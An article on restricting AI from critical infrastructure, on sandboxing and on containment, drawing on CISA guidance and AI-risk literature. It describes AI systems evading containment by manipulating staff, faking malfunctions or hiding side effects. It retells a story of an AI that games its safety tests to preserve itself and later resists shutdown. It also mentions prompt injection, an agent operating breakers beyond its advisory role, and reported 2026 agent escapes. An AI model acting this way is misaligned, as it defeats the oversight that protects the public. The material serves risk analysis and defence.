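# Keeping Advanced AI out of Critical Infrastructure and Military Systems, and Sandboxing as Containment

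## Two ways of limiting what an AI system can affect

Deployment restriction and containment are two strategies for limiting the damage a powerful AI system could do. A deployment restriction is a rule about which systems an AI may connect to or control. It might bar the AI from operating a power grid, a weapon or a robot, even if the AI is technically able to reach it. Containment uses technical measures to keep the AI inside a closed environment, so that it has no route to the grid or the weapon. Both strategies change the AI's surroundings rather than the AI itself, and engineers can inspect a network connection far more easily than the inner workings of a large AI model.

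Much of the debate concerns critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water, transport and communications whose disruption endangers public safety or the economy. Utilities use information technology (IT) for billing, email and planning, and operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The difference matters because OT can hurt people directly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries wrote the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives the examples of a dam, a wastewater plant and traffic signals.

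### An assistant in the control room

Operators in the control room of an electricity network watch voltages, power flows and alarms on their screens. From their desks, they can open or close circuit breakers many kilometres away. These are large switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The company might install an AI agent to help the operators. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and able to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. When a storm brings down a line, the agent would read the alarms, look up which lines are out for maintenance and work out a sequence of switching that would restore supply.

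The company can deny the assistant authority over the breakers. The assistant then drafts a switching plan, and an operator decides whether to carry it out. A looser version of this rule, human approval, lets the assistant prepare the actual command, which takes effect only after a person accepts it.

The company can instead deny the assistant any connection to the breakers by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment that lets a program use only the files, tools and connections explicitly granted to it. The company might grant the assistant a copy of the latest measurements, the maintenance records and a window for displaying answers. The most drastic measure is an air gap, in which the system has no network connection to the outside, so data can move only when somebody carries it across on a disk or types it in.

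CISA recommends limiting both an AI system's authority and its connections. It advises operators to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI systems may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. It also prefers designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI, with no standing route back in. In its worked example, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance has read-only access to plant data and produces recommendations, and engineers can check on it through logs and dashboards. The guidance is voluntary and does not forbid AI control of OT. Where AI does update control logic, CISA asks for safety thresholds and points of human intervention. It also asks operators to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control.

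### Permission and reach

A system can easily be able to reach equipment that it isn't allowed to control. Suppose the company adopts the rule "the assistant only advises" but installs the assistant on a server that shares a network with the breaker controllers, under an account with an operator's rights, because that was the quickest way to get live data. The assistant has no authority over the grid, but nothing except its own behaviour keeps it from operating the breakers. A software fault could send a command. So could an outsider who hides instructions in a document that the assistant reads, an attack known as prompt injection, which CISA lists among the risks specific to AI. An agent with the task of restoring supply quickly might also issue the switching command itself, since that is the shortest way to finish the task.

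A sandbox without a deployment restriction fails more slowly, as people give the system more access. The sandbox enforces whatever permissions its owners choose, whether or not they are wise. The operators may ask for live measurements instead of hourly copies, the vendor may want a remote link for updates, and somebody may add write access for a trial and forget to remove it. Each step has a reason, but together they give the assistant a path to the breakers while the sandbox still works as designed. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a related danger in research laboratories, where a researcher hindered by containment software will sooner or later break something security-critical to work around it. A deployment restriction helps because it settles in advance which connections nobody may add, however convenient they seem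 later.

The rule sets the boundary, and the technical barrier enforces it when the AI, an attacker or a hurried employee does not follow the rule. The barrier must still let the assistant's answers reach a person, or the assistant would be useless. If operators come to carry out every plan it proposes without checking, the assistant effectively controls the breakers, even behind an air gap. CISA warns that operators who over-rely on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill of running equipment manually. Human approval therefore protects the grid only as long as the person approving is able to notice when a plan is wrong.

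The location of the model matters too. An assistant used in a utility's control room may run in the vendor's data centre, in which case the utility's own barriers contain very little of the system. This is presumably why CISA tells utilities to ask vendors where they host their models and whether the product can run on the premises without a continuous internet connection. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model, so someone who steals a copy can run it without any of the first owner's rules or barriers.

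A similar choice arises with embodiment, which means giving an AI system direct control of a robot or other machine that acts on the physical world. A utility could let the assistant's model control a repair robot at a substation, or refuse to. How much a refusal would achieve is disputed. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2014) holds that the danger lies in a future machine's mind, not its body, since a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) without physical means might manipulate people into acting for it. His argument concerns very capable systems. Denying a weaker system a body or a breaker command still helps, because it removes the most direct way of doing harm, even if other ways remain.

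### Why neither strategy replaces alignment

Alignment, the attempt to build AI systems whose goals match what people want, tackles a different part of the problem. The standard terms for the contrast come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*, motivation selection influences what the AI wants to do, while capability control restricts what it can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists Bostrom's forms of capability control. Boxing, an older name for containment, minimises interaction between the AI and the outside world. Stunting limits the AI's abilities or the information it receives. Tripwires are hidden tests that lead to a shutdown if the AI fails them, and incentive methods arrange the AI's environment so that it benefits from cooperating.

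Deployment restriction is not a separate item on that list, but it is the same kind of measure because it limits what the AI can affect without changing its goals.

Bostrom regards all such limits as a supplement to alignment. *Superintelligence 20*, a later guide in the same series, calls capability control "a short-term measure" and says that developers will at some point have to select their systems' motivations. Bostrom gave his reasons in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, available in Amara's transcript. Human hackers find bugs in secure software environments all the time, so nobody should be confident that a superintelligence would find none. Disconnecting it from the network might not contain it either, because human hackers get across air gaps by persuading employees to hand over their account details, and a superintelligence could presumably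 be at least as persuasive. It might also feign a malfunction so that programmers examine it and read something designed to manipulate them, or offer the blueprint of a useful technology with a concealed side effect. Bostrom concludes that developers should plan for the AI to escape, and build one that would still be safe afterwards because it shares human values.

The argument gives a reason to distrust containers, but it doesn't prove that every one fails. It also sheds little light on how long a good one might last, which matters because even a temporary barrier can be very useful. Babcock and colleagues accept that containment is no long-term solution and defend it as a tool for testing. They argue that an AI that had learned human values and helped its makers correct its faults would need no container, but that experience with software suggests developers are very unlikely to get this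 right on the first try. Someone has to examine the early, faulty versions, and it is better to do that behind a barrier.

Capability control raises another worry, even if the AI never escapes. *Superintelligence 13* points out that a confined AI may fall behind a less careful developer's unconfined one, so the cautious developer gains little more than a delay. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free one, or at least useful enough to help its owners reach a more stable position. A utility faces a milder version of the problem, because restricting its AI protects its own breakers but does nothing about an AI that someone else runs without restrictions.

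Not everyone accepts that a very capable AI would be hard to stop. The guide quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that feeds the machine. In the Amara transcript, Bostrom answers that a system is difficult to switch off once people depend on it, and that an intelligent adversary would anticipate the attempt. Dependence is a particular problem for infrastructure, and it can arise without superintelligence. If a network operator's staff can no longer run the grid without an AI assistant, the operator can't practically switch it off. This is a good reason to restrict the assistant's role before staff come to depend on it.

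Restrictions on infrastructure would still be necessary if alignment succeeded, because most of the hazards that concern CISA have little to do with an AI's goals. Models lose accuracy as a plant changes and its data stop resembling the training data. Sensors supply poor data, false alarms distract operators, and attackers tamper with models. An aligned assistant could still black out a city because a voltage reading was wrong. There is reason to keep AI away from the circuit breakers whether or not one believes in Bostrom's superintelligence, although how strong the barrier must be depends a great deal on that belief.

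### From confined programs to AI agents

Technical work on containment began before the worry about AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data its user entrusts to it. Writers on advanced AI later adopted the idea and often the word; Babcock and colleagues treat "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" as synonyms. Much of the early discussion was sceptical. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran role-playing experiments in which he played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Yampolskiy framed the AI version of the problem in computer-science terms in 2012, and the 2017 guidelines were an attempt to turn it into a specification for usable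 software. Rules about deployment took shape later, as AI products spread. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors recommended that AI stay out of high-risk settings, such as the oversight of critical infrastructure, unless its developers could show that it was safe. The OT guidance addressed AI agents by name in December 2025.

AI programs have already escaped containment. In 2026, several of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet in the course of cyberattacks that included a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a utility gives such an agent a network path to its circuit breakers and a rule against using it, it is relying on that rule alone to keep the agent from operating them.

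## The case for keeping advanced AI out of high-stakes systems

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that companies should not be able to deploy AI in high-risk settings until its safety has been conclusively demonstrated. It also argues that AI systems should not accept requests to pursue open-ended goals on their own, such as "make as much money as possible", if this takes a lot of interaction with the real world, at least until research shows that such systems are safe. The paper also opposes using AI where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure.

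The sentence about infrastructure makes no exception for an AI that passes its tests. The exception appears in a summary by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where all three authors worked, which states that AI should not oversee critical infrastructure "unless proven safe". An AI with a good enough safety record could oversee infrastructure under the summary's wording but might not be allowed to under the paper's, because an AI with a spotless record can still be impossible to switch off when it goes wrong.

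### Stricter and looser versions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) made the advice more procedural. Researchers do not agree on which abilities would let an AI slip out of human control, or on how much of each would be dangerous. The playbook therefore directs policymakers to what they can already observe, such as where and why an AI is used, what it can access, and what it is allowed to do. It recommends forgoing some high-stakes uses altogether. A use is high-stakes if a malfunction would cause severe harm that is likely to cascade because the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond. The candidates are uses in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. The risk also depends on the task, since an AI that transliterates archival documents for an army poses a different risk from one in a targeting system. The playbook rules out giving AI direct control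 of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

Other proposals would restrict AI in these systems without excluding it entirely. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, recommend bounded deployment as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. Bounded deployment deliberately limits an AI's authority, connections and possible consequences, and keeps a way to return to manual operation. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also argue for bounded autonomy, and match four modes of human oversight to different infrastructure sectors. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would legally bar unsafe systems from critical infrastructure and let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each withdraw an authorisation.

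Outright opposition to keeping AI out of these systems is harder to find. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* comes close, arguing that organisations should not pause AI adoption. But it also opposes deploying autonomous tools without clear controls, visibility and recovery plans. The dispute is mostly about how much authority an AI may have and who has to prove what.

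The case for exclusion combines four claims, some much stronger than others. First, nobody can yet rule out dangerous AI failures. Second, failures in critical infrastructure and military systems spread quickly and are hard to reverse. Third, once operators depend on an AI, switching it off becomes disruptive. Fourth, society can wait for the benefits or get them by safer means.

### Nobody can yet rule out dangerous failures

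An AI that behaves well in tests may behave differently once deployed. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engine software cut emissions only under laboratory conditions. They also tell a story in which an AI company, like the emissions inspectors, is misled by its tests. The company retrains its new system until it passes tests for bad behaviour, then deploys it without realising that the system has learned to pass the tests while keeping a goal of self-preservation.

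The story is fiction, but the claim doesn't depend on a scheming AI. The playbook also considers "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the AI's goals. In its example, from the older language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, users asked about one very rare string of letters and a model explained the word "distribute" instead. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for that. Developers often learn of such faults only when they happen, so the playbook considers it extraordinarily difficult to show in advance that none remain.

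In infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen point out, AI designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent struggles with cascading failures and crises outside its training assumptions. A grid operator might want help most when a storm takes out several lines and a control centre together, but training data contain few such events. Monitoring the AI may not reveal the problem in time, because a harmful agent can look just like one doing its job until the outcome is apparent, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*.

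Other dangerous industries usually rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular environment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) states that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of July 2025. Developers are sometimes unsure even what their models can do. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, quotes OpenAI's statement of August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of cyber capability, a danger threshold in the company's own safety framework. A developer that is unsure what its model can do can hardly give a utility a complete list of the ways the model might fail.

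The claim holds for general-purpose agents, but it also holds, to some extent, for everything else in the control room. For example, nobody has conclusively demonstrated that human operators will never black out a city. A demand for proof therefore needs to include a numerical limit on the acceptable risk of failure.

### How much evidence would be enough?

A rough calculation with invented figures shows what such a number might look like. Suppose AI control of a grid saves 200 million dollars a year, and a severe failure costs 50 billion. If the yearly chance of a severe failure is *p*, the expected yearly loss is *p* × 50 billion. AI control pays only while

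*p* < 200 million ÷ 50 billion = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent a year.

A yearly chance of 0.004 means one severe failure in 250 years on average. Showing that the AI meets this standard would take about 750 system-years without a severe failure, where a system-year is one system running for one year. If the true yearly chance is *p*, the probability of *n* system-years without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 3/*p*, which is enough to rule out that *p* with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Seventy-five utilities with the same AI would need ten years to reach 750 system-years. If one severe failure occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to nearly 1,200 system-years.

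The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Invented case | Yearly gain from AI control | Cost of a severe failure | Break-even yearly chance | Failure-free system-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200 million | $50 billion | 0.4% | 750 |
| Hard limits on the AI's commands reduce the damage | $200 million | $10 billion | 2% | 150 |
| The failure spreads to neighbouring grids | $200 million | $100 billion | 0.2% | 1,500 |
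| An AI that only advises already saves $150 million | $50 million | $50 billion | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The calculation leaves out the failures that people cause. The break-even chance should be compared with the risk that the AI adds to what human operators already pose. If the operators have a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of causing the disaster and the AI has a 0.5 per cent chance, the AI adds 0.2 percentage points, which is below the break-even chance, so it is still worth having. An AI that was safer than the staff would be worth having even if it saved no money, and more people would die if it were excluded.

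It also leaves out who bears the loss. The savings go to the utility and perhaps its customers, while most of the 50 billion loss falls on everyone who loses power. If the utility would bear only one billion of it, its private break-even chance is 20 per cent a year, fifty times the figure for society. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to the utility alone.

The 750 system-years are also less informative than they look. Developers replace their models far more often than once a decade, and the old version's record may not apply to the new one. Seventy-five utilities that run one model share its faults, so their records are not independent. Attackers look for the conditions that make a system fail and then create them. The AI in the story would also have a perfect record until the disaster, because it behaves well while its owners could easily switch it off.

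Operating experience alone is therefore unlikely to provide the proof that Hendrycks and colleagues ask for, at least for an AI in full control. The second row of the table is more promising, because if engineers can limit the worst the AI can do, they need to know much less about how often it will go wrong.

### Failures can outrun the operators

Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that power grids suffered cascading failures long before AI, but they expect AI to make these failures faster and harder to see. A physical failure may take hours to spread, which gives operators time to respond, but automated systems that act on one another's outputs can pass on an error before anyone has investigated it. Operators who use the same AI model are also exposed to the same weaknesses, so one compromised update could reach many of them at once.

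In their main example, an attacker tampers with a document that a control-room AI assistant consults. The assistant has no autonomous control, but it recommends an unsafe switching action that looks plausible, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. The action stresses neighbouring systems, other tools reuse the same bad information, and the utility and its vendor aren't sure who is responsible for fixing the problem.

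This is a scenario, and Thapa and colleagues say that empirical evidence on AI-driven cascades remains sparse. Failures in ordinary computing offer some indirect support. In Khaleej Times' *Asia's AI ambitions face growing risks* (2026), the consultant Rayad Kamal Ayub summarises Microsoft's report on an outage that November. Maintenance exposed a hidden defect, and automatic redistribution then spread the failure across regions. He also recalls a 2022 data-centre fire that disrupted Kakao, a South Korean internet company. The loss of power disabled its monitoring tools, and the information needed for recovery was concentrated at the burnt site. As far as his account goes, AI caused neither failure, but both show how systems meant to keep a service running can spread a fault or fail along with the service.

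Only some consequences are hard to reverse. Power can usually be restored after an outage, but deaths in hospitals that lost power are permanent. The playbook itself expects that most loss-of-control disasters short of human extinction could eventually be contained, at great cost. But Kolasky warns in *From Code to Concrete* that the possible depth and breadth of digital failures is not well understood.

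Fast cascades are a strong reason to deny an AI direct and unlimited control. They are also a reason to build grids that can stop a cascade, whether it starts with a misbehaving AI, a faulty update or a storm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends such fail-safe mechanisms for power grids, stock markets and supply chains.

### Dependence makes the off-switch expensive

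In the story of the AI that learned to pass its tests, the AI is helpful at first after deployment because its owners would otherwise shut it down. People come to trust it, give it more power and supervise it less. Once it is so widely used that a shutdown would be extremely disruptive, it begins to pursue its own goals and protects some of its hardware against attempts to switch it off. A utility that can't operate without its AI would have to keep running it even after finding an ordinary fault in it.

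Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, argue that AI is already becoming essential to American infrastructure, including managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect that as AI displaces workers, reliance on it will grow and people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They cite the internet as a precedent. Utilities began gradually connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time. When a bank's AI model fails, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, but a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

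AI also depends on infrastructure, since its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A blackout might therefore disable the AI that a grid operator was relying on to restore power.

Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to add resilience measures while AI use is still expanding, before fixing problems or turning back becomes difficult and prohibitively costly. They do not conclude that AI should stay out, but the same urgency applies to exclusion, which costs far more once a utility has reorganised its staff around the AI.

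An AI vendor's bankruptcy could cause the same trouble as a fault in its product. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, says he expects a correction in the AI market at some point. He asks whether operators could work manually or with older systems if an AI product disappeared overnight. Dragos sells security monitoring, so Lee could benefit from alarm about AI in infrastructure, but his question is a good one for any utility to ask before it signs a contract.

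SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. *The Law of Stop* notes that the bill would also have required them to take account of the risk that a shutdown might itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a stricter condition. If dependencies prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown, the operator must restore both options before the AI takes any more safety-relevant actions. This is sensible for a system that can pause, but an AI balancing a power grid cannot easily do so, because the balancing is the safety-relevant action. The operator has to meet the condition in advance by keeping enough people who can run the grid without the AI and making them practise.

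The risk of dependence on AI seems to be the strongest argument for exclusion. Dependence can arise without a hostile AI, and better performance makes it worse because people rely most on systems that rarely fail. However, people can also come to depend on an AI that only gives advice, so banning direct control is not enough to prevent it.

### What waiting would cost

AI can benefit infrastructure. A 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions more capable systems, better business operations and better tools against cyber threats. On the invented figures above, waiting five years for AI control costs one billion dollars, which equals the expected loss from a 2 per cent chance of the 50-billion-dollar failure. That may be a fair price if five years of research make the failure much less likely, but otherwise the utility loses a billion dollars and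 learns very little.

An AI that only advises can already provide many of the benefits. Thapa and colleagues suggest extending its authority in stages. In the last row of the table, advice provides three quarters of the savings. Giving the AI control would add only the remaining 50 million, so the safety record needed to justify the risk is four times as long.

Cyber defence is the hardest area in which to argue for delaying the use of AI. An article from the World Economic Forum (2026) points out that much of the burden falls on municipalities and local providers with small teams, and argues that human professionals cannot work fast enough to monitor their connected equipment. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, takes a similar position in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. After four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, it made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration,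 some of them meant to bring AI-enabled defences into operational technology.

An AI can look for intruders with read-only access, but removing them may require isolating a compromised controller within seconds. The benefits of using AI for defence therefore can't always wait, though the utility could limit the AI's authority to a few reversible actions approved in advance. Even this would carry risk. Thapa and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to trigger a protective AI on purpose, and that several protective systems may react to one another and amplify a disturbance.

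### Competitors, staff and suppliers

Even operators who accept this case may not keep acting on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that deployers may face pressure to cut back on costly safeguards, including limiting permissions and restricting AI to less critical settings. The playbook goes further and predicts that people will give AI systems more permissions and more sensitive roles over time for economic gain, however careful they are at first. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, competitive pressure is already disrupting the old sequence of planning, procurement, testing and gradual integration. Lee reports that boards, executives and investors are pushing for adoption, which leaves less time for testing and reduces scrutiny of new vendors.

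Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, replies that the race is a long one. He argues that success depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and that firms or countries that prepare for recurring accidents could overtake those that took an early lead. He supports this with four scenarios, which show that caution could be an advantage but not that it will be. A long-term advantage also gives little incentive to a manager whose results are due this year.

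The objection that competition will force companies to adopt AI is weaker than it sounds for electricity networks. Most network operators are regional monopolies, so no rival will take their customers if they adopt AI slowly, and a regulator can impose the same limits on all of them at once. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind when they wrote that companies "should not be able to" deploy AI in high-risk settings. Restraint is much harder for rival armies because they have no common regulator.

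Employees may not follow a rule that their company has adopted. "Shadow AI" is the use of AI tools at work without approval, security review or logging. For example, an engineer with a broken controller might describe the fault to a public chatbot and paste the code it suggests into the controller. The plant would then be running the chatbot's code, even though the chatbot has no connection to the plant or authority over it. A flat ban could easily make this more common, since it leaves the engineer's problem unsolved. Thapa and colleagues recommend approved alternatives with logging and access controls.

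A vendor may also add AI to a product the utility has already bought, such as a maintenance tool, through a routine update. The utility often has little means of finding out where the model came from or what it depends on. Inventories of AI components and digital signatures help with that, but, as Thapa and colleagues note, they do not show that the component will behave safely. So the rule has to appear in purchase contracts, which should require the vendor to ask before adding AI or expanding what it can do.

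### Which systems should the rule cover?

Utilities also use narrow models, such as programs that forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity. Thapa and colleagues distinguish these from frontier AI, which can adapt to a new context, reason across different kinds of information, use external tools and support partly autonomous work. A demand-forecasting model does not search for ways around restrictions, and its output is a number that engineers can reject if it falls outside a sensible range.

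Narrow models can still do harm. Thapa and colleagues describe an attacker who manipulates an AI demand forecast, which then interacts badly with the grid's protection logic. But there is little reason to worry about hidden goals in a forecasting model, and the utility can usually go back to an older forecasting method. A ban on all "AI" would exclude useful tools for reasons that apply mainly to general agents. Ordinary engineering tests and limits suit the forecasting model better, while the strict rule should apply to agents that can plan, use tools and issue commands. If a vendor replaces the forecasting model with such an agent under the same product name, the utility's earlier approval should lapse.

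## AI in power grids and other civil infrastructure

How much authority an AI can safely have over a power grid depends partly on how quickly the grid needs a decision. In *Being Accountable is Smart*, a study of European AI law and the grid, Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) point out that control and fault-handling services act too quickly for people to oversee them easily, while forecasting services deliver results early enough for operators to react.

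### How quickly a grid needs decisions

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second when the two are in balance. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and this frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is

rate = *f* × Δ*P* ÷ (2 × *E*),

where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning generators.

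Suppose a 60-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 2 gigawatts of generation. Its frequency starts falling at 60 × 2 ÷ 400 = 0.3 hertz per second. If automatic equipment begins disconnecting customers at 59.3 hertz to prevent a wider collapse, the frequency would reach that level in a little over two seconds. No operator could work out what had happened in that time, so governors, the control devices on the generators, start raising output automatically.

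Protection relays are faster still. A relay measures the current in a line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the wires. On a high-voltage line, the relay and breaker usually clear the fault within about a tenth of a second, roughly half the time a person takes just to react to a light.

Other tasks leave more time:

| Task | Typical time available | What a person can do |
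|---|---|---|
| Protection: disconnecting a faulty line | Milliseconds | Choose the relay settings in advance |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Choose the limits in advance and watch the result |
| Dispatch: deciding how much each power station produces | Minutes | Check unusual results and override them |
| Switching for repairs or restoration | Minutes to hours | Approve each step |
| Planning which power stations to start | Hours to days | Review and change the whole plan |

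People can therefore approve every action only for the entries in the lower part of the table. For protection and frequency control, they have to exercise their authority in advance by choosing settings and limits.

The need for speed does not by itself justify using AI. Relays and governors handled fast control tasks long before machine learning, and engineers can calculate how they will respond. An AI that replaced a relay would have to outperform it, which is much harder than being faster than a person.

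Other kinds of infrastructure operate on different timescales. A town's water tower may hold enough water for many hours, so an operator usually has time to review a pumping schedule. But a valve that closes too fast can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes within seconds. A water company could reasonably let an AI propose the schedule while a conventional controller limits how fast the valves move.

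### What grid operators use AI for

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for more than 27 million customers and manages 90 per cent of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps.

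The tools average the forecasts of seven machine-learning models and use a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Averaging helps when one model is wrong and the others are right, but it helps little when all seven have learned from the same past data and the weather is unlike anything in that data.

ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in electricity prices. It had traced most price anomalies to wrong data entering the dispatch software, and some errors could go unnoticed for over six months under its existing checks. According to ERCOT, early results show that the tool finds the causes faster. This is an attractive use of AI because the tool only examines data and prices, so a missed error or false alarm would not open a circuit breaker.

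ERCOT's more ambitious ideas were still possibilities in August 2025. Machine learning might speed up the calculations that check whether the grid can withstand the loss of a line or generator, so that operators could examine more cases in real time. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might search manuals, estimate restoration times after an outage and recommend emergency actions such as load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. But ERCOT lists serious weaknesses in LLMs, including the absence of safety guardrails and a poor fit with the physical principles of power systems.

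IEEE PSRC, a committee of relay engineers, covers faster tasks in *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, which lists using neural networks to detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. A broken line on dry ground may draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect, yet it can start a fire or kill somebody. The case for AI is clearer here than in tasks that relays already do well. The model would still need careful limits, since a false alarm could cut power to a neighbourhood and a missed fault would leave a live wire on the ground.

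Enthusiasm for AI varies across the industry. Utility Dive quotes Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute as saying that executives who were sceptical of AI five years earlier now use it in innovative projects. PJM (2024), the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, was more cautious, concluding from its own experiments that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

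ERCOT describes several obstacles that help explain the slow pace. Its data are scattered and often incomplete, and few of its staff have experience with machine learning. It also has to follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose definitions may need revision before grid operators can properly put protected systems in the cloud. Many of the largest AI models run in the cloud, so these standards may be keeping some AI away from grid controls, although they weren't written for that purpose. If NERC revises them to make cloud computing easier, it will also affect how much access AI can have to the grid.

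### AI at different levels of control

CISA and its partner agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, use the Purdue model to describe where AI fits in an industrial system. The model sorts computers and equipment into levels by their distance from the physical process.

Level 0 contains sensors and devices that move things, such as valves and motors. AI developers can use data from this level to train models. Level 1 contains local controllers. Some newer controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

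At level 2, operators supervise a single process or production line through control software and screens. AI models at this level monitor equipment for early signs of trouble. Level 3 covers a whole site and includes databases of past measurements, called historians. Models at this level can predict when a machine will need maintenance or recommend actions to operators.

Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where LLMs and AI agents may improve office workflows or analyse plant data alongside IT data. CISA notes that LLMs are typically found at these levels, possibly working on data exported from the plant, while predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3.

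This is common practice rather than a rule, but it would be a sensible default because narrow models are easier to test and limit than LLMs.

The level at which an AI runs does not alone show how much it can affect. One of CISA's examples at the business levels is autonomous defence of both OT and IT systems. Such a program might run far from the machinery and still be able to cut a controller's connections. A utility should therefore record each AI's level and the physical actions it can cause.

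CISA advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) environments. AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions, and it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false output.

An LLM that recommends load shedding is a hard case for this advice, because the operator would still formally make the decision. But CISA's concern about false information applies just as much to a recommendation, and the operator would have little time to check it in an emergency. It would be safer for the LLM to find the relevant page of the emergency manual and show it to the operator unaltered. The LLM could still pick the wrong page, but the operator would at least be reading approved instructions.

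### Data, oversight and fail-safes

CISA prefers that plants send data out without giving the AI a standing route in. When data must reach the business network, the agency recommends one-way transfers and audited staging buffers. A staging buffer is an intermediate store where the plant leaves a copy of its measurements for the AI to collect, and security staff can inspect what passed through.

A one-way transfer of data out of a plant is enough for forecasting or maintenance planning, which need only measurements, but not for an AI that operates equipment, which must also send commands back. The exported data also need protection. CISA warns that a central collection of plant data could help an attacker plan a more precise attack, and that a model trained on short-lived measurements may retain traces of them for much longer.

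For human oversight, CISA wants staff to know how to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or a machine's vibration. It also recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity. If the assistant in the control room used an operator's account, investigators might be unable to tell which of them had opened a breaker.

Operators also need to know how many alarms will probably be false, and CISA tells them to compare false positives with the rate of real problems. Suppose a utility has 200 generators, of which two will fail within a month. A model catches 90 per cent of coming failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy machines. On average, that gives 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alarms and 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false ones. Only about 15 per cent of the alarms are real, even though the model sounds accurate. Engineers who inspect five or six healthy generators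 for every faulty one may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Some oversight has to work even when nobody is watching. CISA recommends setting thresholds that trigger a return to conventional automation. Utilities should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and insist on being able to turn AI features on and off in the products they buy. Before using an AI system in a working plant, they should test it on dedicated equipment and then on realistic systems outside production.

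Traffic signals have a simple fail-safe. In the United States, a separate monitor in the roadside cabinet checks for conflicting green lights and, if it detects them, switches the junction to flashing lights, whatever the main controller is doing. An AI could set signal timing without being able to give crossing traffic green lights at the same time. The monitor would block this most dangerous mistake, but it wouldn't prevent bad timing or traffic jams.

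Grids are harder because engineers can't list every dangerous combination of switches in advance. CISA also acknowledges gaps in the available tools. International technical standards for AI mostly concern IT, and it is still unclear whether methods for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for operational technology.
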